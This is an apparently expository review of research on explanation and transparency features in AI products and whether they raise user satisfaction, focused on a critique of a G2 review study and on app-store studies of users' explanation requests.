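# What users say about explanations and transparency in AI products, and whether explanation features raise satisfaction

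## What counts as an explanation, and how users' views of it are recorded

An explanation feature is any part of an AI product that shows the user why or how the system produced an output. Examples are the line "because you watched" above a row of films and a link to the web page behind a chatbot's answer. Designers and researchers also use two broader terms. Explainability is how well a user can understand a system's outputs. Transparency is openness about the system in general, including its reasons, sources and actions, and which model is running. Companies usually add explanation features hoping users will like and trust the product more. Whether research finds that they do depends a good deal on what counts as an "explanation" and how users' views were collected.

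Explanations are needed because many AI systems are black boxes, whose users see the inputs and outputs but nothing in between. In *Unraveling The Black Box*, a University of Gothenburg thesis, Yu (2024) distinguishes two remedies. Transparency, in Yu's narrower sense, means that someone can inspect the model's structure. Interpretation means describing the model's inner workings in terms the user understands. A company can provide transparency without interpretation. For example, publishing annotated code may help a developer find a fault, but a doctor or judge who has to act on the system's advice will probably learn little from it.

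### Four things a product can disclose

A product can disclose the reason for an output, as a reading app does when it suggests a thriller with the words "Because you've read mysteries". This example comes from Apple, whose guidelines for app designers call such a line an attribution. A product can also disclose its sources, as an AI search engine does when it links to newspaper articles beside its news summary. It can disclose the steps or actions it took. For example, a travel assistant might list the sites it searched, the dates it tried and the form it filled in. A product can also disclose which model answered, with a small label under the reply.

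A product can offer one kind of explanation without the others. A list of links doesn't show why the system picked those pages or whether the answer follows from them. A log of actions shows what an assistant did but may not show why. Users also want different kinds of explanation at different moments. A shopper puzzled by a recommendation wants a reason, while a student writing an essay wants a source. When a user explicitly asks for missing information of this kind, researchers can count that as an explanation need.

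The model label drew public complaints in August 2025, when OpenAI moved ChatGPT to GPT-5 and introduced a router, which chose a weaker or stronger variant for each prompt. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that many users resented the loss of control and that some suspected deception. The router also broke for part of a day. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that this had made GPT-5 look "way dumber", and OpenAI promised to show more clearly which model was responding. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, judged that the biggest single complaint was instead the loss of an older model, GPT-4o.

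### Explaining the subject and explaining the system

The word "explanation" can also refer to an explanation of either the subject or the AI system, and the difference matters to anyone counting reviews. Suppose a pupil photographs the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 and a homework app displays the steps: factor it into (x − 2)(x − 3), set each bracket to zero, and read off x = 2 and x = 3. These steps explain the mathematics, but not why the app chose factoring over the quadratic formula, how it read the handwriting, or how likely it is to be wrong. A five-star review that says the app "explains everything so clearly" is probably praise for the mathematical explanation, but a keyword search for "explain" will group it with a complaint that an app gave no reason for what it did.

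Specialists also have trouble with the word. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi and colleagues (2019) asked 49 human-computer interaction practitioners to look for examples of 18 design rules in 20 AI products. In eight instances, participants confused the rule about explaining the system's behaviour with the rule about making clear what the system can do, and the researchers reworded both.

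Chatbots make this distinction harder to draw, because users can take visible reasoning, the text a model writes and displays before its answer, as both a worked solution and an account of how the model got there. It is a faithful explanation only if it describes what produced the output, and users can't tell that by reading it. In *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, a review of 73 research papers, Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024) point out that an explanation can misdescribe the model and still strike the user as understandable, trustworthy and sufficient. Praise for an explanation is therefore evidence of how users perceived it, but doesn't establish that it is accurate.

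### What designers hope explanations will do

Microsoft, Google and Apple have all published advice for product builders on explanations. Their shared aims are for users to roughly understand the system, trust it to the right extent and catch its mistakes.

Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of the company's guidebook for AI designers, focuses on calibrating trust, so that users know when to rely on a prediction and when to apply their own judgement. For example, when a running app recommends a route after 6 p.m., Google wants it to display a note that its recommendations don't take street lighting into account. "Be careful on your evening run" alone gives the runner no information to base a decision on. Google also recommends partial explanations, which cover only what bears on the user's decision, and sometimes no explanation at all. A phone camera that adjusts to the light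 does what people expect, so explaining its adjustments would only distract them.

Some of the possible aims Apple lists for attributions are more commercial. Attributions may help people build a mental model of a feature, soften the effect of mistakes, promote trust over time or encourage people to change what they do in the app. Apple also warns that a very specific reason can make people feel that the app is watching them. For a music recommendation, Apple considers "Because you listen to pop music" more useful than "97% match", because only the first gives the listener something to act on.

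Microsoft's guidance focuses most on error. Its *Guideline 11*, part of the advice for when the system is wrong, is to give users access to an explanation of why the system behaved as it did. *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework* (Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues, 2025) gives product teams a procedure for dealing with over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI* presents a version of this procedure with three design goals: realistic mental models, signals that prompt users to check, and easier checking. It also warns that remedies can backfire. Explanations can raise trust even when they are incorrect, and so can the mere presence of sources.

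That warning is in tension with other Microsoft guidance. In *Responsible AI*, Microsoft states that the "ultimate goal" is for every interaction to build trust, but it also asks for "appropriate trust". These two aims conflict whenever the system is wrong, because a good explanation would then lower the user's trust in that answer. Google PAIR suggests a way to reconcile them. A warning may reduce trust in one prediction but still lead people to use the product more in the long run, because they are disappointed less often. That is plausible, but Google gives no figures to support it.

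When Amershi and colleagues ran their test, "Make clear why the system did what it did" was among the rules that products broke most often, and participants rarely judged it irrelevant. One wrote of a shopping site, "I have no idea why this is being shown to me." Another complained that a navigation app always called its route the best without giving the criteria. However, the researchers had recruited design professionals through mailing lists at a large software company and told them to look for violations, so the participants may have questioned things that an ordinary shopper would not.

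### Where users' views come from, and how each source leans

Public reviews are the easiest evidence to gather in bulk; one study of business software used 108,998 of them from the review site G2. A satisfaction rating is a user's overall score for a product or an interaction, such as one to five stars, and often comes with some text. Reviewers select themselves, which favours very pleased and very angry users, and vendors can bias the sample by asking happy customers to post. The rating also reflects price, speed, bugs and customer support, so any effect of an explanation feature is a small part of it. The text is incomplete too, because people seldom write about something that works as they assumed it would. Transparency may be a baseline expectation, meaning a quality that users notice mainly when it is missing. If so, a thousand reviews that never mention it could come from contented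 users or indifferent ones.

Forum posts lean more towards complaint. In August 2026 a subscriber to Perplexity, an AI search service, complained on Reddit that the web version no longer showed which model had prepared an answer, and added that no other post seemed to mention it. *'Comet Has Been Gutted'* (2026), an anonymous article on the blog The AI Downside, includes the post and acknowledges that Reddit is a self-selecting sample skewed towards complaints. Such posts provide detailed, dated evidence of what can annoy people, but they don't show how many people it annoys.

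Usage logs include the majority of users, who never give feedback, but they record only what users did, not why. A user may click a source link out of curiosity, out of distrust or by accident. One who does not click may be satisfied or may never have seen the link. The company also owns the logs and decides which figures to publish.

Interviews can reveal users' motives, but only for a small group, and people may be polite about a product in front of its makers. Surveys reach more people, but their wording influences the answers. For example, people asked whether an AI system should explain its decisions have little reason to say no, because the question doesn't mention the time or screen space an explanation would take.

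Experiments provide the strongest evidence of cause. If a researcher randomly assigns half the participants to a system with an explanation and half to the same system without it, the researcher can attribute a later difference between the groups to the explanation. The usual weakness is that experiments don't closely resemble real use. Of the 77 user studies that Kim, Maathuis and Sent examined, 33 tested systems on lay people who were not the intended users, mostly recruited from online crowd-work platforms. Studies with expert users, such as doctors and teachers, had only 24 participants on average.

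### Satisfaction, trust and correct reliance

Satisfaction is the user's judgement of the experience. Trust is a willingness to depend on the system, which users can state in a questionnaire or show by following its advice. Correct reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers, treats trust, understanding, usability and the joint performance of human and AI as separate outcomes.

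A hypothetical case shows how much they can differ. An assistant answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and users accept or reject each answer. One group sees only the answers, and another sees the same answers with an explanation.

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, out of 5 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Right answers that users accept, of 80 | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong answers that users accept, of 20 | 8 | 14 |
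| Correct decisions, of 100 | 82 | 82 |

The explanation raises the rating. It also raises trust, in the sense that users accept 90 answers instead of 78. But over-reliance rises too, with users accepting 70% of the wrong answers instead of 40%. The number of correct decisions stays the same because users accept six more right answers and six more wrong ones. Three research teams could study these same users and accurately report a benefit, no effect or a harm, depending on which result they measured. Which result matters most depends on the stakes, since accepting six more wrong answers is far more serious when they are drug doses than when they are film recommendations.

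Users often rate an answer before they find out whether it was right. A fluent explanation makes the system look competent immediately, whereas checking the answer takes work. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) critiques the assumption that "ideal users" can assess a system perfectly from the information available. Users vary in ability and motivation, and even a technically sound explanation can do harm.

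Findings therefore depend heavily on the choice of measure. Google PAIR's sample questions for testing confidence displays cover how far people trust a recommendation, what would increase that trust and how satisfied they are with the explanation. The group on the right of the table would report high trust and satisfaction. Microsoft's suggested tests also include satisfaction, but they add task accuracy, which requires checking users' results against the correct answers.

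Academic practice is scattered. Kim, Maathuis and Sent found that only 19 of their 73 papers used an evaluation framework that any other study in the sample also used. Even a shared instrument rarely survived intact. Four studies used the same nine-item questionnaire on satisfaction with explanations, and none used it in its original form: two kept eight items, one kept five, and the fourth gave no details. Trust was by far the most popular outcome, in 46 of the 77 studies, against 22 for satisfaction with the explanation and 20 for performance on the task. (The count for trust is probably inflated, since the reviewers had used the word as a search term.)

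Because the measures vary so much, conflicting results are hard to interpret. Some of the studies that compared an explanation with none found a benefit, some found no effect, and others found a benefit only for certain users or on certain measures. The disagreement may reflect real differences between products, or only differences between questionnaires. A meta-analysis of trust, which pools many experiments into one estimate, has the same uncertainty. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (2025) is harsher, arguing that the field's user studies are badly designed, hard to repeat and remote from real users. Kim, Maathuis and Sent excluded chatbots from their review, so their counts describe decision-support tools, such as credit scoring, better than the assistants behind many of today's complaints.

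## Business software: 108,998 reviews on G2

G2 is a website where people review the software they use at work, with separate boxes for what they like and dislike about a product. Pasch and Ha (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction and User Satisfaction*, used 108,998 of these reviews, covering 249 AI products, to test whether seven qualities, including explainability, go with higher star ratings. Reviewers who wrote favourably about explainability gave slightly higher ratings, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This is weak evidence that business users don't much care about explanations, mainly because most of what the study counted as "explainability" had little to do with explanations.

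Pasch and Ha started from the design advice of Microsoft, Google and Apple, since the 249 products had no single designer whose intention could be compared with the results. They predicted that users who thought a product followed this advice well would be more satisfied. They grouped the companies' principles into seven dimensions: feedback (whether the system learns from what users tell it), adaptability, customization, explainability, error recovery, reliability, and privacy and security. Their explainability dimension includes transparency, interpretability and ethical alignment, so it is much broader than telling a user why an output appeared.

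### From review text to a score

Pasch and Ha used a program called BERTopic to sort the reviews by topic. BERTopic uses a language model to turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers (Grootendorst, 2022). Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so "It froze during the export" and "the app keeps crashing" end up close together, although the only word they share is "the". BERTopic then shortens the lists and groups the texts that have similar numbers. Each group is a topic, and texts that fit no group are outliers.

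The program describes each topic by its most distinctive words, using this weight:

weight of a word in a topic = (its count in the topic) × log(1 + A ÷ its count in all topics)

Suppose A, the average number of words per topic, is 1,000. If "refund" appears 50 times in one topic and 100 times overall, its weight there is 50 × log(11), or about 120. If "the" appears 60 times in the same topic but 60,000 times overall, its weight is about 1. So the topic's description includes "refund" but not "the".

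BERTopic produced more than a thousand topics from the G2 reviews. To decide which ones concerned explainability, Pasch and Ha embedded each topic's top ten words and the design principles behind each dimension, then assigned each dimension the ten topics with the most similar embeddings. No one read a sample of reviews to check that the ten topics assigned to explainability contained remarks about explanations.

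BERTopic also estimates how probable it is that a text belongs to each topic. Pasch and Ha ran the two boxes of the form separately and combined the probabilities into two scores for each review and dimension:

sentiment = (sum of the ten topics' probabilities in "like") − (sum of their probabilities in "dislike")

coverage = (sum of the ten topics' probabilities in "like") + (sum of their probabilities in "dislike")

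Suppose a reviewer of a sales tool writes under "like", "It tells me why the AI ranked each lead, and the chatbot is pleasant," and under "dislike", "It crashed twice last month, and the AI can be slow." Suppose also that BERTopic gives the "like" text a probability of 0.30 for a topic on AI and 0.20 for a topic on chatbots, both of which belong to the explainability dimension. It gives the "dislike" text 0.10 for the AI topic and 0.40 for a topic on crashes, which belongs to error recovery. The explainability sentiment is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40, and the coverage is 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60. The error recovery sentiment is 0 − 0.40 = −0.40.

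In Pasch and Ha's main results, each point of explainability sentiment is associated with 0.046 more stars, and each point of error recovery sentiment with 0.215 more. The remarks about explainability therefore add 0.40 × 0.046, or about 0.02 of a star, to the predicted rating, and those about crashes subtract 0.40 × 0.215, or about 0.09. The predicted rating is about 0.07 of a star lower than for a similar review that mentions neither.

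### What the ratings show

Those coefficients come from a regression, which estimates how much the rating changes when one score rises by a point and everything else in the model stays the same. This version also controlled for the product's category, the company's age and its number of employees, which reduced the sample to 103,361 reviews. The standard error measures the uncertainty of each estimate. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate and shows the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well.

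| Dimension | Change in stars per point of sentiment | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error recovery | 0.215 | 0.071 | 0.076 to 0.354 |
| Adaptability | 0.176 | 0.102 | −0.024 to 0.376 |
| Customization | 0.114 | 0.049 | 0.018 to 0.210 |
| Privacy and security | 0.099 | 0.052 | −0.003 to 0.201 |
| Reliability | 0.079 | 0.060 | −0.039 to 0.197 |
| Explainability | 0.046 | 0.063 | −0.077 to 0.169 |
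| Feedback | −0.002 | 0.034 | −0.069 to 0.065 |

Pasch and Ha count four dimensions as significant: error recovery, adaptability, customization, and privacy and security. With controls, only error recovery and customization are significant at the usual 5% level, so only their confidence intervals exclude zero. Adaptability and privacy and security are significant at the looser 10% level.

Explainability passes neither, but its interval is wide. Favourable remarks about explainability could go with anything from slightly lower ratings to 0.169 more stars, which is more than the estimate for customization. The result is non-significant because the interval includes zero, but the data also fit a modest benefit, as large as that of qualities the study counts as successes.

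The study was also less likely to detect a modest benefit than its size suggests, because very few reviews had much to do with the explainability topics. If the true figure for explainability were 0.10, about the same as the estimate for privacy, a study with this standard error would reach significance only about 35% of the time. Pasch and Ha equate 0.21 to 0.25 stars with about 0.35 standard deviations, so ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 0.65 stars. By a rough calculation from that figure, the explainability sentiment of a typical review differed from the average by only about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. A score of 0.40, as in the invented review, would therefore be extremely unusual.

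The study also doesn't firmly establish that error recovery matters more than explainability. Error recovery's link with ratings is statistically significant and explainability's is not, but showing that the two links differ requires testing the difference directly. The two estimates differ by 0.169. If they are independent, that difference has a standard error of about 0.095 and an interval from −0.017 to 0.355. Error recovery probably does have the stronger link with ratings, but the evidence falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

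All of these effects are tiny compared with the differences between reviewers. R-squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a regression accounts for, was 0.02 with the controls and rounded to 0.00 without them, so the seven sentiment scores alone accounted for less than half of one percent of the variation. Even for error recovery, a typical difference in sentiment between reviews goes with a rating difference of well under a hundredth of a star. The coefficients can still be correct when R-squared is this low, but a product manager couldn't use these scores to predict whether a customer will give four stars or five.

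The regression also has no variable for whether a product offered an explanation feature. It compares reviewers who wrote about certain topics in one box with reviewers who wrote about them in the other box or not at all. A product with excellent explanations that no reviewer mentions would look the same in the data as a product with none.

### Technical and non-technical reviewers

Pasch and Ha sorted reviewers into five groups by job title to see whether explanations matter more to some users than to others. Technical staff, such as software engineers and data scientists, had explainability coverage 0.064 standard deviations higher than writers, the comparison group. That difference is very small, though it was the largest such difference for any of the four dimensions that concern the system's inner workings. The groups are also imprecise because software formed them from the wording of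 the titles. Common titles among the "writers" include "COO" and "Mr", and "Content Writer" appears among the technical roles.

Technical staff mentioned explainability more, but the link between explainability sentiment and the rating was not detectably different for them. Pasch and Ha tested 35 combinations of job group and dimension. One or two of that many tests will usually look significant by chance, so they applied a Bonferroni correction, which lowered the p-value threshold to 0.05 ÷ 35, or about 0.0014. Only explainability among marketing and sales staff met that threshold.

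Pasch and Ha treat this as a lone exception and conclude that the dimensions affect satisfaction in much the same way whatever a person's job. That seems premature, because the exception concerns the dimension that showed no clear link on average, and an average can hide a group for whom the link is different. One surviving result out of 35 is weak evidence, but it is a reason to look at marketing and sales tools separately before deciding that explanations make no difference to ratings.

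### What the explainability score measured

An appendix to the paper lists the ten topics behind each dimension, with some of their most distinctive words. For explainability the topics are:

- language processing, automation and user-friendliness
- intuitiveness and search
- AI, models and machine learning
- probabilistic reasoning and algorithms
- comprehension and sentiment analysis
- chatbots and conversational AI
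- rule-based systems
- monitoring of machine-learning models
- language processing and entity recognition (picking out names and places in text)
- embeddings, biases and predictions

None of the word lists includes "explain", "transparent", "interpret" or "source". The closest topic is probably model monitoring, which a reviewer might mention when praising a tool for showing what a model is doing. Most of the other topics are about AI in general. In the invented review, 0.20 of the explainability score came from the remark that the chatbot was pleasant. A review that praised a tool as "intuitive" would also have scored well on explainability, even if the tool gave no reasons for anything it did.

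The first word listed for one topic is "transparency", followed by "visibility" and "information access". The matching procedure placed this topic under privacy and security. If some reviewers praised a product for being open about how it works, their remarks may therefore have contributed to the estimate for privacy, which was about twice as large as the one for explainability. But the transparency topic is only one of the ten behind the privacy estimate, so there is little basis for saying it produced the result.

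General talk about AI probably filled the list because embedding similarity measures how related two texts are, and "AI transparency" is closely related to "AI". The rule that every dimension gets exactly ten topics made this worse, because it fills the list even if the reviews produced only one or two topics on the subject. Pasch and Ha considered using a minimum similarity score instead, but rejected it because some dimensions would have had far fewer topics than others, though a very short list for explainability would have been informative.

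The job-title result could also be due to the technical words on the list, since engineers and data scientists are more likely than writers to mention embeddings, inference and model monitoring, whether or not they care about explanations.

The matching worked much better for error recovery. Its topics cover crashes, outages, debugging, glitches, error codes and undo features, most of which a reviewer would mention when software fails, though one topic, on installation and setup, looks out of place. So the study compared a fairly accurate measure of complaints about broken software with a poor measure of opinions about explanations. Unsurprisingly, the more accurate measure showed the clearer link with ratings.

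Grootendorst writes that BERTopic assumes one topic per document and that its probabilities are only a stand-in for a mixture of topics, whereas latent Dirichlet allocation treats a document as a mixture. Pasch and Ha say the opposite, that BERTopic lets a review contain several topics while older methods such as latent Dirichlet allocation assume a single dominant one. If Grootendorst is right, BERTopic handles a "like" box badly when it praises the price, the support team and the explanations together. Pasch and Ha acknowledge that their results could change with different settings and judgement calls, and suggest that experts check the matching in future work.

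### Baseline expectation or bad measurement

Pasch and Ha suggest that explainability and reliability may be baseline expectations, which few users praise but many would complain about if they were missing. They also suggest that explanations may matter more in fields such as finance and healthcare, and that users may value a quality without writing about it.

The baseline-expectation argument is plausible, but the study can't test it. If it is right, complaints about poor explanations should lower ratings, while praise for good ones should add little. The sentiment formula subtracts complaint scores from praise scores, so the regression treats a point of praise as raising the rating by exactly as much as a point of complaint lowers it. Suppose that praise adds nothing and a full point of complaint lowers the rating by 0.20 stars. If praise scores have three times the variance of complaint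 scores, the regression will produce a single coefficient of about 0.05 for both.

Bad measurement can produce the same figure. Suppose explainability matters equally in both directions, at 0.20 stars per point, but only a quarter of the variance in the score reflects real opinions about explanations. If the rest comes from comments about AI that are unrelated to the rating, the estimated coefficient shrinks to a quarter of its true size, which is again 0.05. Those comments may not be entirely unrelated, since people who praise "the AI" are often praising the whole product, which would push the coefficient up. Pasch and Ha's estimate of 0.046 fits both accounts equally well.

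There is more evidence for bad measurement, because the list of topics shows it directly. The baseline-expectation argument also has some trouble explaining why error recovery had the largest coefficient, since people surely notice error handling mainly when something has gone wrong. For the argument to explain the explainability result, users must notice only bad explanations and also seldom complain about them. Pasch and Ha could check this with their existing data by entering the "like" and "dislike" scores into the regression separately, ideally after people have read the reviews and marked which ones discuss explanations.

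Other researchers have had the same difficulty. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025) used language models to label Reddit posts by the kind of trust or distrust they expressed. Transparency was among the hardest categories for the models to detect, even when the prompt included worked examples. Users may express the idea indirectly, with a phrase like "no clue where it got that number", which uses none of the words in a design guideline. A lack of comments is also hard to interpret. *The AI Invisibility Effect* (2026) found that 47.4% of the apps in consumer app stores used AI, but only 11.9% of reviews mentioned it.

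### Who reviews on G2, and what the stars mean

According to G2's *Research Scoring Methodologies*, the star rating comes from a question about how likely the reviewer is to recommend the product. Reviewers answer on a scale from 1 to 10, and G2 halves the answer. Pasch and Ha describe the rating as a measure of satisfaction, but an accountant might be quite happy with a specialised tool and still give it a 6 because few colleagues would need it. On the 1-to-10 scale, the estimate for explainability is less than a tenth of a point.

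The reviewers are not a random sample of users either. Vendors can invite their customers to post, and G2's *Community Guidelines* allow them to reward reviewers with gift cards or charity donations if the review is labeled to disclose this. Vendors may not invite only happy customers or reward only positive reviews. G2's *Trust & Safety Index* (2026) reports that people submitted 244,078 reviews in the summer 2026 season and that G2 removed 12.7% of them as fake, including 5.0% for abuse of incentives. Those figures are from well after the study and cover only the cases G2 detected, so they don't show how many fake reviews were in Pasch and Ha's data.

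TrustRadius, a rival review site with an obvious interest in the comparison, alleges that the selection is severe. Its *FTC Incentivized Review Guidelines Welcome to the Party* states that 60% of the G2 reviews labelled "organic" in a large sample had five stars, against 33% of those that G2 had gathered without the vendor's involvement. If this is even roughly right, it affects how to read the regression, because a reviewer who would give five stars anyway can't raise the score for good explanations but can still lower it to three after a crash. This ceiling hides the benefit of pleasant extras much more than the harm from failures, so it makes error recovery look more important relative to explainability.

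G2's current rules also let some reviewers, such as those with a verified LinkedIn account, draft a review with a chatbot as long as the review reflects their own experience. This complicates any later study that infers what people care about from the words they choose.

### Similar studies with other methods

In an earlier study, *A Lexical Analysis of Online Reviews on Human-AI Interactions*, Arbab and Fang (2024) analyzed 55,968 reviews from G2, Product Hunt and Trustpilot without predefined dimensions. They reduced the vocabulary to 586 adjectives and nouns, then used factor analysis to find sets of words that tend to occur in the same reviews. None of the 15 resulting themes was explainability. The closest was one they labeled "Ethical AI decision making", whose strongest words were "ai" and "content".

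This is weak evidence that business users rarely think about explanations, because many of the factors mostly identify the type of product under review. "Plagiarism" goes with "checker", "accounting" makes up a factor of its own, and "anaconda" goes with "python" because Anaconda is a toolkit for the Python programming language. Reviewers name what a product is for far more often than they comment on its explanations, so a method that looks for frequent word patterns will tend to miss explanations even when some reviewers care about them.

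The closest thing to a replication is Pasch and Cha's *Do Ethical AI Principles Matter to Users?* (2025), which also analysed more than 100,000 G2 reviews of AI products but reached a different result. It used language models to measure sentiment on seven dimensions from the European Union's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, including transparency. All seven were associated with higher satisfaction. The association was stronger for non-technical users and for end-user applications, whereas Pasch and Ha found no general difference between job groups.

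The two studies share a first author, a website and a similar number of reviews, so their results probably differ more because of how opinions were measured than because users' wants changed. The contrast supports the suspicion that Pasch and Ha's score missed much of what reviewers wrote about transparency. It doesn't settle whether explanations make people more satisfied, because reviewers who are delighted with a product tend to write warmly about everything in it, and that alone could make all seven links positive.

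## App stores: what reviewers ask to have explained

App-store reviewers sometimes ask direct questions, such as why an app forces them to hold the phone upright or what a red symbol means. Researchers can count these questions by hand, which avoids the main weakness of the G2 study, which relied on software to estimate which reviews were about explainability. In *Explanation Needs in App Reviews*, Unterbusch, Sadeghi and colleagues (2023) labelled 5,564 reviews by hand and found that about one in twenty asked for an explanation. Most of those reviewers wanted to know how to use the app, why a feature was missing, what something cost or what had gone wrong. Probably no more than about a fifth asked why the system had produced a particular output.

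### What counts as an explanation need

Unterbusch and colleagues define an explanation need as a knowledge gap that a user intends to close. The reviewer must express the need explicitly, by asking a question or in some other way. Rhetorical questions such as "What the hell?" don't count, because the writer doesn't expect an answer. Requests for action alone, such as asking the developer to check a fault, don't count either.

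The researchers developed their categories from 1,730 reviews of eight apps, including a baby tracker, a credit-reporting service and two navigation apps. One coder marked 130 reviews as possibly expressing a need for explanation, and further rounds of checking cut these to 77. The team then added reviews of other apps, bringing the total to 285 needs in five categories.

| Category | What the reviewer wants to know | Example | Needs | Share |
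|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | How to do something, or what the app can do | "How do you edit from this app???" | 53 | 18.6% |
| Interaction | Why the app behaves as it does in normal use, or what a symbol means | "why does the app force portrait mode?" | 59 | 20.7% |
| Business | What the app is for, what it costs, what it does with data | "Do I have to pay for it on all devices?" | 37 | 13.0% |
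| Dissatisfaction | Why something changed, is missing or doesn't work for them | "It just keeps getting worse. Why do you do this?" | 92 | 32.3% |
| Errata | What caused an error, or how to fix it | "Is it a loading problem or a glitch??" | 44 | 15.4% |

The training, interaction and business categories make up 52% of the needs. Reviewers in these categories only lack information, so a good explanation would solve their problem. The other reviewers also have a problem that an explanation can't fix. One asked why a database let people add entries but not edit or delete them, and would presumably still have wanted an edit button after hearing the reason.

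### How many questions concern an algorithm

Questions about an algorithm's decision belong to the interaction category. One reviewer wrote that it "doesn't make sense" that their credit score had risen by ten points over three months and then dropped by seven. The category also includes questions about fixed design choices and the meaning of symbols, and Unterbusch and colleagues give no separate count for algorithms. At most 59 reviews, or about 1% of the total, could be about an algorithm's decision.

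That limit leaves out questions about what caused an obviously wrong output, which were counted as errata. Even if all 44 errata questions were of this kind, questions about outputs would make up only 36% of the needs and under 2% of the reviews.

Missing features account for at most 92 needs, since the dissatisfaction category also includes unwelcome changes and features that don't work for a particular user. Prices and subscriptions account for at most 37, because they share a category with privacy and the app's purpose. Errors and failures account for 44.

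Few of these apps are marketed as AI products, and a baby tracker makes few decisions that anyone would question. The rate also varied a lot between apps. None of the 100 reviews of one fitness app contained a need for explanation, while 15 of the 100 reviews of the McDonald's app did. In the credit-reporting app, five of the ten needs were interaction questions, compared with a fifth of needs overall. This is consistent with people asking for reasons when a decision affects them, but the sample is small.

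The figure of one in twenty also depends on who labels the reviews. Two people labelled the same 485 reviews and agreed on 95% of them, mostly because nearly all reviews contain no explanation need. Of the 37 reviews in which at least one of them saw a need, both saw it in only 13. The rate would be 6.2% using one person's labels and 4.1% using the other's. Unterbusch and colleagues consider the labels reliable, citing an agreement measure designed for rare categories. That seems fair for the dataset as a whole, but less so for the few reviews that may contain an explanation need.

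*Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which 84 software users needed explanations of how to interact with a system more than explanations of its behaviour. This is consistent with the review counts.

### Finding the questions automatically

Reading thousands of reviews to find a few questions is slow, so Unterbusch and colleagues tested whether software could do it. Their simplest method flagged any review containing a question mark or the word "why". Their best method was BERT, a language model they trained further on labelled reviews. Both scored 93% on a sample in which half the reviews expressed a need for explanation.

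A more realistic test used 486 reviews of four other apps, and 24 of those reviews contained explanation needs. BERT found 19 of the 24 (79% recall) but also flagged about 32 reviews that contained none, so only 37% of its flags were correct (its precision). The simple rule found 16 of the 24, with 39% precision.

Precision fell mainly because explanation needs are rare. BERT wrongly flagged about 7% of ordinary reviews in both tests. The realistic test had 19 ordinary reviews for every one that expressed a need, so the wrongly flagged reviews outnumbered the ones that expressed a need.

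The paper's headline score of 86% hides this problem. It is an F-score, which combines recall and precision, but with a weight that makes recall count for almost everything. With BERT's recall, a precision of only 10% would have reduced the score for finding needs from 79% to about 78%. (The 86% is the average of that 79% and a 93% score for recognising ordinary reviews.)

The weighting makes sense for a developer, who would rather read three flagged reviews to find one question than twenty unflagged ones. It is less useful to a researcher who wants to know how many users ask for explanations, because BERT flagged about 51 of the 486 reviews, and only half that number contained a need. Counting the flags alone would double the estimate.

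### Answering the questions

A company can answer a reviewer directly or build the answer into the app. *Automating Explanation Need Management in App Reviews* (Obaidi, Deters and colleagues, 2025) examines how this works at Graphmasters, a German company whose NUNAV apps spread drivers across different routes to reduce congestion. The aim was to send each question to the team that could answer it and identify answers worth adding to the product.

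The researchers found 158 explanation needs in 148 of 2,366 reviews (6.3%). They included implicit needs, where a reviewer expresses confusion without asking a question, so the rate isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one. A filter of words and phrases found 131 of the needs but also flagged 417 other passages or reviews, which again shows how hard this search is to automate.

Many of the published examples are everyday product questions. One reviewer asked, "Why does the app sometimes vibrate?" Another asked whether the app supported Polish, and a third asked about an upcoming version for motorcycles. Obaidi and colleagues had a category for questions about algorithms, which support staff most often assigned to the routing team. They don't report how many explanation needs it contained, so there is no count of people who asked about the app's choice of route, even though its routing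 algorithm is its main selling point.

According to the company, it had resolved 139 of the 158 needs. The rest were mostly too vague to answer or unrelated to its apps, such as a question about updating a Volkswagen's navigation system. This suggests that most explanation needs can be answered, often with an existing reply, since only 15 required a new one. But a member of the support team judged whether the needs had been resolved, and the reviewers weren't asked whether the answers had helped or made them like the app more.

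The Spotify study by Obaidi and colleagues also tested whether a language model could draft the explanations. For each of 58 reviews, ChatGPT 3.5, now outdated, summarised the complaint without the emotion, turned the summary into a requirement beginning "The system must explain", and wrote a short text for the app to display. Four requirements engineers, whose job is to specify what software should do, wrote their own versions for comparison.

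Eight other engineers then chose between the requirements without knowing who had written them. They picked the human version 296 times and ChatGPT's 168 times, mostly because the human ones seemed more relevant and correct. Fourteen ordinary users chose between the explanations and also preferred the human versions, but by a smaller margin, 447 to 365. All 14 users agreed on only three of the 58 pairs.

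None of the engineers had worked on Spotify, and ChatGPT relied on what it had learned about the app in training. If a reviewer asked why shuffle keeps playing the same songs, both explanations would be educated guesses. Users gave correctness as a reason more often than anything else, but those who lacked the knowledge to check could only judge whether an explanation seemed correct. Their votes therefore show which explanations were convincing. A faithful explanation would require information from Spotify's own system.

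### In 2018, reviewers mostly wanted control

Reviews of apps that rely heavily on algorithms should contain more questions about algorithms. *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications* (Eiband, Völkel and colleagues, 2020) covers 45,448 Google Play reviews of Facebook, Netflix, Google Maps and Google Assistant, most of them from the summer of 2018. An earlier version, *When People and Algorithms Meet*, covered 35,448 reviews and left out Google Assistant. The researchers searched more broadly than Unterbusch did, looking for any problem that users might trace to an algorithmic decision, whether or not the reviewer asked for an explanation.

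They kept only negative reviews of three stars or fewer, which left 9,960. Software sorted these into 104 topics, and two researchers read the ten most typical reviews of each. Dropping the topics about bugs and general usability left 30, covering 2,698 reviews, or 27% of the negative ones.

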